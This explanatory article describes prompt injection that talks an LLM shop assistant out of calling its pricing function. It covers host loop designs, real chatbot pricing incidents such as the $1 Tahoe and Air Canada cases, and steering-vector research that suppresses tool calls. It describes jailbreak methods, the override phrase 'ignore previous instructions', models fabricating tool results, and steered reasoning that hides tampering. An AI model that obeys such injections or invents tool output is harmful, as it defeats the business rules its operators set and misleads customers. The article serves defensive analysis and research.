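# How prompt injection can make an LLM application skip its own business logic by suppressing a function call

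## How an application comes to depend on a function call

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built on a large language model (LLM), in which someone supplies text that makes the model depart from its developer's instructions. The best-known attacks make the model do something harmful, such as leak private data or run an attacker's command, but prompt injection can also make a model skip a step. Many companies keep their business logic (prices, discount limits, identity checks) in ordinary code and let a model choose when that code runs. If a user can get the model to answer without calling the code, and the application accepts the answer, it never applies the company's rules.

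A large language model takes in text and writes a continuation of it. On its own, it cannot look up a shop's prices or charge a card. Developers therefore surround it with an ordinary program, the host, which sends the model messages and determines what happens to each reply. The first message is usually the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see. A shop's system prompt might tell the model that it is a sales assistant and must get every total from the pricing code.

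Function calling lets the model ask for that code. Along with the messages, the host sends a description of each available function, giving its name, purpose and the arguments it needs. The model can then write a function call, or tool call, which is a structured request that names one function and fills in its arguments. The request has no effect by itself. Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, describes a small shopping assistant with three functions, which search for products, fetch the details and price of a single product, and ask the shopper a clarifying question. When a shopper wants a shirt, the model writes the name of the search function and a keyword, and Prakash's Python code carries out the search.

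### The host's loop

Most hosts of this kind run some version of the following loop each time the user types something.

```
messages = system_prompt + history + user_message
repeat:
    reply = model(messages, function_descriptions)
    if reply contains a function call:
        result = run the named function
        add reply and result to messages
    else:
        show reply to the user
        stop
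```

The model keeps no memory between requests, so the host sends the full conversation history each time, including earlier messages, function calls and results. If the reply contains a function call, the host runs the function, adds the result to the messages and asks the model again. The model may then call another function or write an answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define an AI agent by this cycle of prompting a model, processing its output and feeding the results back.

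The `else` branch handles a plain-text reply, one with no function call in it. A chat assistant needs this branch because people also say thank you or ask about opening hours, and those messages don't require a calculation. The loop also needs the branch in order to finish, since a customer who asks for a price must eventually get a text reply that states it.

The host in the pseudo-code checks only whether the model's current reply contains a function call. If it doesn't, the host shows the reply to the user, whether the model copied the total from the pricing function's result or made it up. A developer who tries the assistant a few dozen times and sees correct totals will conclude that the pricing rules are in force, when they apply only if the model calls the pricing function.

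Small details of the loop can determine whether a function runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models for fabricated tool use, in which a model reports a result that no function produced. On one set of runs, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Models with a larger share of runs without any function call also tended to fabricate more (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). Among the commercial models, 469 runs contained no executed call. In 462 of them, the model had written a call but also a final answer in the same reply. The host checked for a final answer first, so it ended the loop without running the call, and the user read the result that the model had predicted.

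That host put the two tests in the opposite order from the pseudo-code above, so the function never ran even though the model had asked for it. The interface also affected how often the model issued calls. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 61% of runs on this host and in 93.5% with the model's built-in function calling. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But any host that gives text priority over calls will skip the function when it receives both, regardless of the model's age.

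Prakash's assistant, by contrast, has no plain-text branch. The code takes the first function call out of the reply and acts on it. If there is no call, the code fails, and the shopper gets an apology with an error message. Even a clarifying question has to arrive as a function call. That closes most of the gap, but the clarifying function accepts free text, and the host displays the text unchanged. Nothing in the code would stop a model from putting an invented price in the question. Only a call to the function that holds the rule protects the shop.

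### A quote for three items

Suppose a shop sells an item at £120 and has written a function, `build_quote`, to work out totals.

```
build_quote(item, quantity, discount):
    subtotal = price_list[item] * quantity
    discount = the smaller of discount and 10%
    return subtotal * (1 - discount) * 1.20
```

A customer wants three items and asks for 80% off. The system prompt tells the model to use `build_quote` for every total, so the model writes a call with a quantity of 3 and a discount of 80%. The function looks up the price and calculates a subtotal of £360. It caps the discount at 10%, which leaves £324, then adds 20% tax and returns £388.80. The request for 80% off does no damage because the cap is in code that the customer's words cannot alter.

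Now suppose the customer persuades the model not to make the call, perhaps by insisting that a manager has already approved the discount, or that the pricing system is out of date and the assistant should do the sum itself. The model takes 80% off £360, which gives £72, adds the tax and replies that the total is £86.40. The arithmetic is right and the tax is included, but the model has not applied the cap or anything else the shop might have put in `build_quote`, such as a stock check or a minimum order. This is a skipped call, meaning one that the developer intended but the model did not make.

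The customer can do this because the system prompt and the customer's message both reach the model as text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which lets an attacker put instructions where the developer expected data. They compare it to SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and tells the server to ignore the rules and hand over the cash. A language model might comply with such a request, though no human server would.

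Security researchers call it direct prompt injection when the user types the text, as in the shop. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or the result of a function, and the user may be the victim. Neither kind has to look like an attack. For example, Prakash's assistant screens each message for eight suspicious phrases, including "ignore previous instructions", but a customer who claims to have a manager's approval would pass that screen.

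A model can also skip a function call when no attacker is involved. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "tool bypass" for a model that simulates a tool's output instead of invoking the tool, and notes that this also bypasses security and audit controls. On a forum for builders of voice agents, a developer posting as lukasandrei2525 complained that an agent failed to check its price list 99% of the time. That is one person's rough estimate, but it suggests that a user who wants 80% off may need little persuasion to make a badly configured assistant skip the call.

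### The same reply in four hosts

What the £86.40 costs the shop depends on what the host does with the sentence.

The simplest host only shows the customer the total, £86.40, in the chat window. No money moves, and to buy anything the customer has to use the shop's ordinary checkout, which charges the ordinary price. The harm is that the shop's assistant has put a false price in writing, and the customer may take a screenshot and ask the shop to honour it.

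A second host takes the price from the assistant's last message, using code that finds the amount after the pound sign and sends it to the payment service. This works in testing because the amount there is always the one that `build_quote` returned. After the skipped call, the host charges £86.40, which is £302.40 too little. Web developers know an older version of this mistake. Sourcery's *Business Logic* gives the example of an online shop whose checkout accepts the total that the customer's browser sends, so an attacker can edit the request and buy a $100 item for $1. In the chat version, the model's message replaces the browser's request, and the customer influences it through the conversation.

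The third design looks much sounder. The host offers the model a second function, `place_order`, which takes an item, a quantity and a total. After the customer agrees to the quote, the host sends the whole conversation history back to the model, including the model's own sentence about £86.40, and the model writes a call to `place_order` with 86.40 as the total. The call is well formed, so the host runs it. `place_order` may even check that the item exists, the quantity is a whole number and the total is positive, and this call would pass. But the function's author assumed that any total arriving there had come from `build_quote`. Nothing in the call shows where the number came from, and the order looks like a normal sale in the logs.

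Microsoft (2024) describes a similar attack, in which a user of a banking-style assistant asks for a list of transactions and includes a different user number in the request. The model may pass that number to the search function instead of the one the application supplied. The damage depends on the services behind the assistant. If they act with the user's own permissions and enforce them, the user cannot reach anyone else's records, though the injection may still reveal information that the developer did not want the application to show. The damage from an attack on `place_order` likewise depends on what the function accepts from the model without checking.

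The fourth host recomputes the price at checkout. It takes the item and the quantity from the basket, runs the pricing code itself and charges £388.80, whatever the chat contains. This is a back-end check, a test that the shop's own code makes against its own records. The customer has still seen £86.40 on the screen and may complain, so the fourth host faces the same dispute as the display-only host, but the shop does not lose the money. The recomputation protects the shop only if it starts from the shop's records. A checkout that multiplied the quantity by a unit price taken from the conversation would be as vulnerable as the third host.

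### Four conditions

The four outcomes come from one skipped call, so the skipped call alone is not what makes the attack succeed. It needs all of the following:

1. The call is optional. The model is free to reply without calling the function that holds the rule.
2. The host accepts a reply that arrives without the call, and carries on as if nothing were missing.
3. Something downstream gives the text an effect, such as a payment, an order or a customer's legitimate expectation.
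4. Nothing checks the result independently of the model.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the attack fails or has less effect. Prakash's assistant mostly removes the second condition, because a reply without a function call produces an error. A later version of his code targets the first condition with the tool-choice setting, an option in the model's API that can force the model to make a call. The checkout that recomputes the price removes the fourth.

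People are most likely to misjudge the third condition. A developer may be right at launch that the assistant "only talks". But if someone later adds `place_order`, or another team starts feeding chat transcripts into the order system, the assistant's sentences begin to affect orders even though the pricing function and the prompt haven't changed. Whether the display-only host meets the condition is arguable. It does if the shop has to stand by what its assistant wrote, which is a legal and commercial question that can't be answered from the code.

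### How this differs from a harmful call

Most research on attacks against function-calling models is about making a model do too much, rather than suppressing a call. In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026), every attack aims to get the model to call a malicious function. Some attacks put the instruction in the user's query. Another adds a line to the end of every function's description, telling the model to use the malicious function instead. That line also suppresses the legitimate call, but only as a step towards the malicious one. AppSec Labs' *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API* describes a security assessment at a company that had connected its support chatbot directly to its internal systems, with no access control between them. When the testers politely asked for something extra, the chatbot called the function that exports all users.

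A harmful call has to pass through the host, which can refuse functions that are not on a list, check the user's permissions, or ask a person to approve the action. The call also leaves a record. When a call is skipped, none of these controls are triggered. Access control would have stopped the export at AppSec Labs' client, but it can't make a function run. The cap in `build_quote` is a good safeguard, but it fails here because the attack keeps the model from calling the function.

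Skipped calls are also hard to notice. Red Hat warns that a working agent can stop calling its tools after a developer switches to a different model, and that the logs may contain no obvious error because nothing crashed. To find skipped calls, an operator would have to know which conversations should have included a call and look for those without a log entry for it.

An attacker can combine the two attacks. In the host with `place_order`, the customer first gets the model to skip one call and then benefits when it makes another with a false argument. In the second call, the function is permitted, the customer is genuine and the number is plausible, so a defence that inspects only that call may miss the attack.

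### Where it sits in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by what the attacker is trying to damage. A user who suppresses a pricing call is carrying out a direct prompting attack, more specifically a direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018). Their goal is an integrity violation (NISTAML.02), in which the attacker makes a system perform poorly against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe nearly this case, noting that when an LLM works as an agent, a user may try to "manipulate tool usage and API calls".

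Integrity fits this attack better than availability, although Vassilev and colleagues list an attack with the same mechanism under availability. In that attack, "inhibiting capabilities", an injected prompt tells the model that it may not use certain functions. But they list it only for indirect injection, and they define an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's or processes' access to the system. The customer in the shop takes nothing away from other users, and wants the assistant to keep working but give a wrong answer. The attack could also be classed as misuse, their category for users who get around restrictions that the owner has placed on a system, though their examples there are mostly about harmful content.

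### What has been published

The idea of persuading a model not to make a function call goes back at least to Greshake and colleagues in February 2023. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. To avoid planting anything on the public web, they hid instructions in the comments of a local web page, which the assistant could read through the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. One instruction told the model not to call its search function, which "often succeeded, although not consistently". They gave no success rate and left measurement to later work. They concluded more generally that when a model controls when and how to call other services, an attacker can sabotage those calls. In their scenario, however, the attacker is a third party and the victim is the user, who gets a worse search, and the attack doesn't bypass any company rule.

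Searches found no published case of the exact failure in the example, where a customer talks the model out of calling the pricing function. The nearest account comes from XICTRON, a company that builds AI features for online shops and has an interest in selling protection for them. In its scenario, a product review contains a hidden note that the customer is entitled to a 40% discount, and the shop's assistant repeats the offer. XICTRON distinguishes a discount that the shop grants, which reduces its margin, from one that the assistant only promises, which leads to a dispute over the advertised price. The same distinction applies in the example between a host that charges £86.40 and one that only displays it. Unlike the example, XICTRON's scenario involves an indirect injection and no skipped function.

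In the forum thread *Is there any Easy way to defend Promotion injection?*, a pizza-ordering bot from a programming course accepts a two-for-one offer that the user made up. Akamai, a security company, describes attackers who make a model skip validation steps by inserting forged function results into the conversation history. It recommends that every back-end function check its own inputs.

The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that the failure is rare, because a skipped call produces no error. Even a shop that found an £86.40 order among its sales would notice the wrong price long before it noticed the missing function call.

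## Chatbots that promised prices in plain text

A chatbot can put a false price in writing without skipping a pricing function, because it may not have one. Most of the evidence about what happens after a chatbot gives a false price comes from bots of that kind. None of the four cases below is a proven skipped call. Two of the bots had no pricing function, as far as the accounts show, and too little has been published about the other two to tell. The company's problem is much the same either way, because the customer has the text and wants the company to honor it.

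### A car for one dollar

In late 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a chat window on its website labelled "powered by ChatGPT". Chris White, a software engineer who was browsing for a car, asked it to write a Python script to see how general it was, and it did. White posted screenshots. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), someone copied them to X, where they went viral, and other people then visited the site to see what else the bot would do.

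One of them, Chris Bakke, used a simple form of direct prompt injection. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, he first gave the bot a new objective, to agree with anything the customer said, and told it to end each reply by declaring the offer legally binding. He then got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and its reply included the declaration. Fast Company puts the car's price at $76,000.

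It is less clear that the model skipped anything. Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers, supplied the bot. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes the product as GPT-4 linked into dealership systems, so it may have had a price lookup, but none of the reports mentions one.

The host only displayed the text. No order followed, and nobody received a Tahoe. Fullpath shut the bot down on that dealer's site, so the harm to the two companies was some embarrassment and the loss of the chatbot. Business Insider and Futurism both state that the offer was not legally binding, which is surely right, though nobody took it to court.

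Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said the logs showed people trying for hours and mostly failing. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused silly requests and insisted on talking about cars. The viral screenshots are therefore the successes from a much larger number of attempts, and no one has published the total. The Autopian tested the bot about a day after the story broke, found it locked down, and could not confirm the screenshots first-hand.

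### A free pizza

The pizza bot in *Is there any Easy way to defend Promotion injection?* accepted a promotion after a much milder message, which did not try to change the bot's objective. The learner who posted the transcript ordered a small pepperoni pizza and mentioned a buy-one-get-one-free campaign on the website, which would make a small cheese pizza free. The bot repeated the offer and asked whether it had understood correctly. The learner said yes, chose pickup, and asked for the total. The bot replied that it was $7.00, the price of the pepperoni pizza alone.

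The bot did ask for confirmation, but from the person who had made up the promotion, which would catch a misheard order but not a false claim.

In an undated forum post about a course exercise, a learner asked whether to block invented promotions in the chat or let the order system reject them. The bot had no function to skip, and the learner mentions an order system only as something a developer might put behind it. This post is the only evidence, and no real pizza shop lost anything.

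### Eighty per cent off

In February 2026, the owner of a small British business asked a legal-advice forum on Reddit what to do about a customer who had ordered more than £8,000 of goods after the shop's chatbot offered 80% off. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* and many other outlets repeated the story, but all of it comes from the owner's anonymous posts. Neither the customer's account nor the chat log is available.

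According to the owner, the bot was meant to answer questions and had no authority to give discounts. Championat, a Russian news site, reports that it had worked well for more than six months before one customer spent an hour with it. The customer asked it to show how good it was at maths and percentages, moved on to percentage discounts on a hypothetical order, and acted impressed by the answers. The bot then produced a discount code and offered 25% off, which it raised to 80% as the conversation went on. A phrase filter like Prakash's would probably have let all of these messages through.

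The shop's order system correctly rejected the discount code, which did not exist in its records. Hinojosa reports in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal's blog post on the case, that the customer then paid a deposit on the order and typed the code into the comments. The order system did not check the text of comments, so the false price reached the owner as a customer's request.

The owner wrote that honouring it would mean losing thousands of pounds on materials alone. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer refused, threatened to go to the small claims court and set a three-day deadline. The owner eventually cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, explaining that the code was not valid.

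As far as the owner's posts show, the bot had no connection to the list of valid codes, so this was not a skipped call either. A shop that gave its bot a function for checking codes would be better off, provided that the bot called it.

### Stories that may be false

A single post is weak evidence, and companies have disputed some of the stories that spread this way. In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that users had got McDonald's customer-service assistant to debug Python code. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence that this happened, and that the company believed the screenshots and videos were fraudulent. This account is not conclusive because the source is unnamed, but the posts all used the same image as proof, which weakens their claim.

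The Chipotle story, from about a month earlier, is harder to settle. Posts claimed that the restaurant chain's bot, Pepper, could write software. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokesperson, said that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers got Pepper to write Python code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out the protocol behind the chat window, and another, Rob Dezendorf, used it to connect Pepper to a coding program. Chipotle then changed its product to stop this. The original image may have been fake even if the bot could write code.

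Both stories are about free coding help, not prices, but they are a reason to ask who has confirmed each of the pricing stories. Fullpath acknowledged the prank on the Chevrolet bot and acted on it, so that case is better confirmed than the McDonald's one. Only the owner has confirmed the British case. The Air Canada case is by far the best documented, because both sides had to present their evidence to a tribunal.

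### The Air Canada refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained this.

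Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay. In February 2024 Moffatt won most of the claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

Moffatt had not tried to manipulate the chatbot, so this was not prompt injection. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is impossible to say whether the bot skipped a function call. The conversation also took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may have been an older, scripted kind with no language model choosing between functions. The case does show that the policy was stated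 correctly on one page of the website but had no influence on the chatbot's answer.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which in Canadian law has five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must reasonably have relied on it, and the reliance must have caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

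He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

Rivers set the damages at C$650.88, calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. The written reasons contain two C$10 addition errors in the airline's favour, so the correct difference is C$670.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

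### Rulings and guidance since 2024

A small-claims decision over a few hundred dollars settles little by itself, but a German court has since reached a similar result. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, wrongly told visitors that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave its judgment in May 2026. The association has published the judgment.

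Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, and that no human had decided on those answers. It also said the supplier had trained the bot only on the company's own texts, which contained nothing false about the doctors' qualifications. The judges still held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct. After the association complained, Aesthetify had added an instruction to the bot's prompt and a filter that removed the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped. The judges treated this as proof that the company had enough control over what the bot told people. They also compared the bot to a program that assembles contracts from a user's answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed that program's output to the company behind it.

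The judgment forbids the false statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the judgment may be overturned. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, reads the German and Canadian decisions as a sign that courts may hold companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their websites tell people. The firm found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

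Britain's Competition and Markets Authority takes the same position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, its guidance for businesses published on 9 March 2026, about a month after the British owner's post. It says companies are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. Companies must answer questions about prices accurately, and a breach of consumer law can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance would be little help to a customer who had talked the bot into the price, but it would matter a great deal to a shop whose bot misquoted prices to everyone.

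A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026. A user had asked a general AI app about university admissions. The app gave a wrong campus address, insisted it was right, and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The user sued. According to Liang, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the app's provider, because an AI system is not a legal subject and its output does not express the provider's intent. Sixth Tone reports that the developer had not authorised the system to speak for the company in that way. Neither side appealed.

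The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. The Hangzhou court was deciding whether a machine's promise creates an obligation, and the tribunal in British Columbia never held that it does. Moffatt won because the airline carelessly gave him wrong information about its fares and he lost money by trusting it. The chatbots also differed, since one was a general-purpose app offering to pay a penalty and the other was an airline's support bot describing the airline's refunds.

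Hinojosa would go further and treat the chatbot as the company's apparent agent. Under that doctrine, a business is bound by its agent's acts if its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the agent may do them, whatever the agent's real instructions were. A branded chat window in an official support channel could well create that belief. The shop might then have to honour the price, whereas the tribunal's approach only compensates the customer for relying on it. Hinojosa accepts that the British case can be resolved more simply because of what the customer did.

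### Promised prices and charged prices

Under those legal tests, it matters whether a customer attacked the chatbot or simply believed it. Bakke dictated the reply about the $1 car and could hardly claim to have relied on it. The British customer, who spent an hour raising the discount, would probably fail for the same reason. A screenshot of the last message would not show that hour, so a shop in that position needs the full conversation log. The customer in XICTRON's scenario did nothing to cause the false offer and would have a much better claim.

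In 2026, BMW Toronto withdrew an offer that its chatbot had made without any known attack. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that a customer, Zack Giacomelli, asked whether the dealer would buy back a car. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the loan. A sales representative then called to explain that Quinn was a chatbot and that the real offer was C$20,000. The sales manager said that an employee's miscommunication had led the bot to present the loan balance as the dealer's offer, and that Quinn's only job was to pass on offers people had made. The dealer honoured the higher figure after the broadcaster CBC asked about it, paying C$7,162.79 more than it had intended.

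In these cases, no computer charged the false price. Someone at the company always had the chance to refuse it, and the outcome depended on the law, how far the customer had relied on the text, and publicity. If a host copies the model's figure into a payment, the money leaves the company's account before anyone has read the conversation, and the company then has to ask for it back.

Air Canada charged Moffatt the correct fare for both flights, and its staff applied the correct refund policy. The airline owed damages because its chatbot had described a different policy, so recomputing the price at checkout would not have helped.

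## How a model decides between calling a tool and replying

In the shop example, the customer gets around the discount cap by getting the model to answer without calling `build_quote`. The model makes that choice the way it writes everything else, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a special marker) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the software that runs the model picks one of the high-scoring tokens.

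Many models, including Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, begin a function call with a marker that has no other use. If the reply starts with this marker, a function call follows, while an ordinary first word usually means the customer gets a plain-text reply. The choice therefore often depends on whether the marker has the highest score at the first step. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) call this the call-or-no-call decision in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*

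There are exceptions. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some calls start partway through a reply. The gpt-oss models have no single opening marker. In the format OpenAI documents for them, the model first writes an analysis message and then a message addressed to a particular function. Other reasoning models also write out their reasoning before calling a tool or replying.

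### One verb, 500 pairs

A prompt that offers functions is several hundred tokens long, and any part of it could affect whether the model calls one. Gong and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would flip this choice. They gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, a function that writes a file, followed by a request about a piece of code. Each request came in two versions that differed only in the opening verb, which was either an action verb (add, build, complete, save or write) or an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). In one pair, the model calls the file-writing function when asked to save the body of a short Python function, but answers in text when asked to explore it.

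They collected 500 of these pairs from public sets of programming exercises, used 300 to study the mechanism and kept 200 for testing. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the model's choice, which partly explains the clean split between the two versions.

To find out where in the model the verb takes effect, the researchers used activation patching. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. For each token in the prompt, it holds a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. The researchers ran the "save" prompt and recorded the vector at one layer and one token. Then they ran the "explore" prompt, replaced its vector at the same layer with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model now opens with a call, the recorded vector must have carried the information that led to it.

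The swap worked at the verb in the early layers, but in deeper layers it worked at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. Replacing the vector at that token in layer 24 produced a function call on every analysis prompt in the test set.

### The tool-call vector

Swapping whole vectors shows where the choice is, but each one also carries details of the particular exercise. Gong and colleagues averaged those details away by subtracting one version of each pair from the other and taking the mean over the 300 training pairs:

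$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[\,h(x_i^{\text{action}}) - h(x_i^{\text{analysis}})\,\right]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's vector at layer 24 for the last token of prompt $x$. The result, $\mu_\Delta$, is the tool-call vector. It has the same number of dimensions as the model's own vectors, so a researcher can add it to them or subtract it from them while the model is running.

Adding the vector to the analysis prompts in the test set raised the share that opened with a call from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it from the action prompts lowered the share from 100% to 0%. The marker's average score rose from 25.1 to 32.5 with the addition and fell from 32.3 to 24.8 with the subtraction, so each edit moved the score slightly more than the verb had. As a control, a random vector of the same size made the model call on 18.7% of analysis prompts and stopped only 2.3% of calls on action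 prompts.

The perfect results are not very surprising, because the prompts were selected for a perfect contrast. The tests on other material are more informative. The vector also gave full control over calls to search the web, query a database and send an email, although the researchers had to adjust its strength for each, and the prompts again came in pairs that differed by one word.

They then tried the vector, unadjusted, on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that are much closer to the shop. The telecoms conversations they used ran from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered the model at least 16 functions. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would otherwise have made at the next step, against 1.5% for a random vector. Adding it turned 70.0% of plain-text replies into calls, while adding a random vector turned none. Qwen3-8B was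 the hardest of the seven models to suppress. In the other six, subtracting each model's own vector suppressed between 61.3% and 97.0% of calls.

The last test used requests without an action verb, such as a question about whether something is true or a remark that the user hasn't got round to a task yet. From 600 such requests, the researchers took 160 that had led Qwen3-8B to make a call. Subtracting the vector suppressed 93.1% of those calls. Five of the other models stopped making calls, while IBM's Granite-3.3-8B made only 35.5% fewer.

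Chen and colleagues reached a similar result in August 2026 without using pairs of verbs. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to open with a call, then subtracted the average vector of the lowest-ranked questions from that of the highest-ranked. Subtracting twice this difference cut the call rate to zero in all five models, and adding it raised the rate to 100% in four and 82% in Qwen3-4B.

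It is less clear that a single vector fully explains the decision. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier by the same team, uses a separate vector for each type of tool. Those vectors also changed how often models called tools, but different tools produced largely different patterns inside the model, and the patterns did not line up neatly along one direction. The paper does not explain how steering can work so well when the underlying structure is so irregular.

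### A tendency to call, and words that suppress it

Gong and colleagues found that the system prompt already makes a tool call likely and that a verb such as "discuss" suppresses it. The verb "write" seems to do little to prompt the call.

The researchers first tried neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process", and the mean probability that the reply would open with a function call was 0.85. With analysis verbs it was 0.004. They then removed parts of the system prompt to see which ones made the model tend to open with a call. The prompt had three parts: the model's role instructions, the function descriptions, and a format template that shows the model how to write a call.

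| Parts of the system prompt kept | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role and function descriptions | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The format template creates the tendency to call a tool. With nothing else in the system prompt, the model opens with a call almost every time, even when the user asks it to discuss something. The function descriptions make the model sensitive to the wording of the request. The tendency also depends on the user giving the model a task. With all three parts in place, Qwen3-8B never opened with a call after an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question.

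To see how an analysis verb lowers the probability of a tool call, the researchers split the computation in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 small components called features. Features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the gap between the two versions as those more active on action prompts, and the same imbalance appeared in all seven models. One of the strongest features on the analysis side was linked to words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". When the researchers switched off just five suppressing features, the model called the tool on 25.5% of analysis prompts, up from 3.0%. Switching off randomly chosen features in the same layers had almost no effect. The five features don't account for most of the suppression, but they show that it is an active process.

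Whether the model calls a function depends on how well the request fits the functions available, not on the verb alone. When the model had only the file-writing function, "review" led to a call 4% of the time and "write" 100% of the time. When it had a function for submitting reviews, the rates were 100% for "review" and 34% for "write". A shop therefore gains little by filtering out verbs. A customer who asks to "discuss the price", for example, may well trigger `build_quote`.

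The tendency to call tools also varies a good deal between models. In Chen and colleagues' August experiments, with a system prompt that permitted tools but did not require them, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of questions, while a 30-billion-parameter model in the same family did so on 83%. A developer can't assume that a model will call a function by default just because it is available.

### Whether reasoning comes too late

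Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. A developer might hope that reasoning about a price request for a few hundred words will remind the model to call the pricing function. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model has already chosen between calling a tool and replying when the reasoning starts.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vector and predicts whether the model will end up making a call. They trained probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with a call than to a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.9 for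 every combination of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of the four. Their accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases.

The researchers then built a steering vector much as Gong and colleagues had: they took the average vector before a call and subtracted the average before a plain-text answer. They subtracted this steering vector while the model worked on 100 examples that normally led to a call. At the highest strength, Qwen3-4B dropped 49% of its calls on When2Call and 26% on BFCL, while GLM-Z1-9B dropped 11% and 58%, respectively. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

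Reasoning did not protect the calls, and Qwen3-4B dropped fewer of them (18% and 20%) with its reasoning switched off. When steering did flip a choice, the written reasoning often included a justification for it. In one example, a user asks for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the model normally calls the search function after five sentences. Under steering, it writes almost three times as much, raises the possibility that the function needs a state as well as a city, and ends by asking the user for more details. A reader of that transcript would see a cautious assistant and could not tell that someone had tampered with it.

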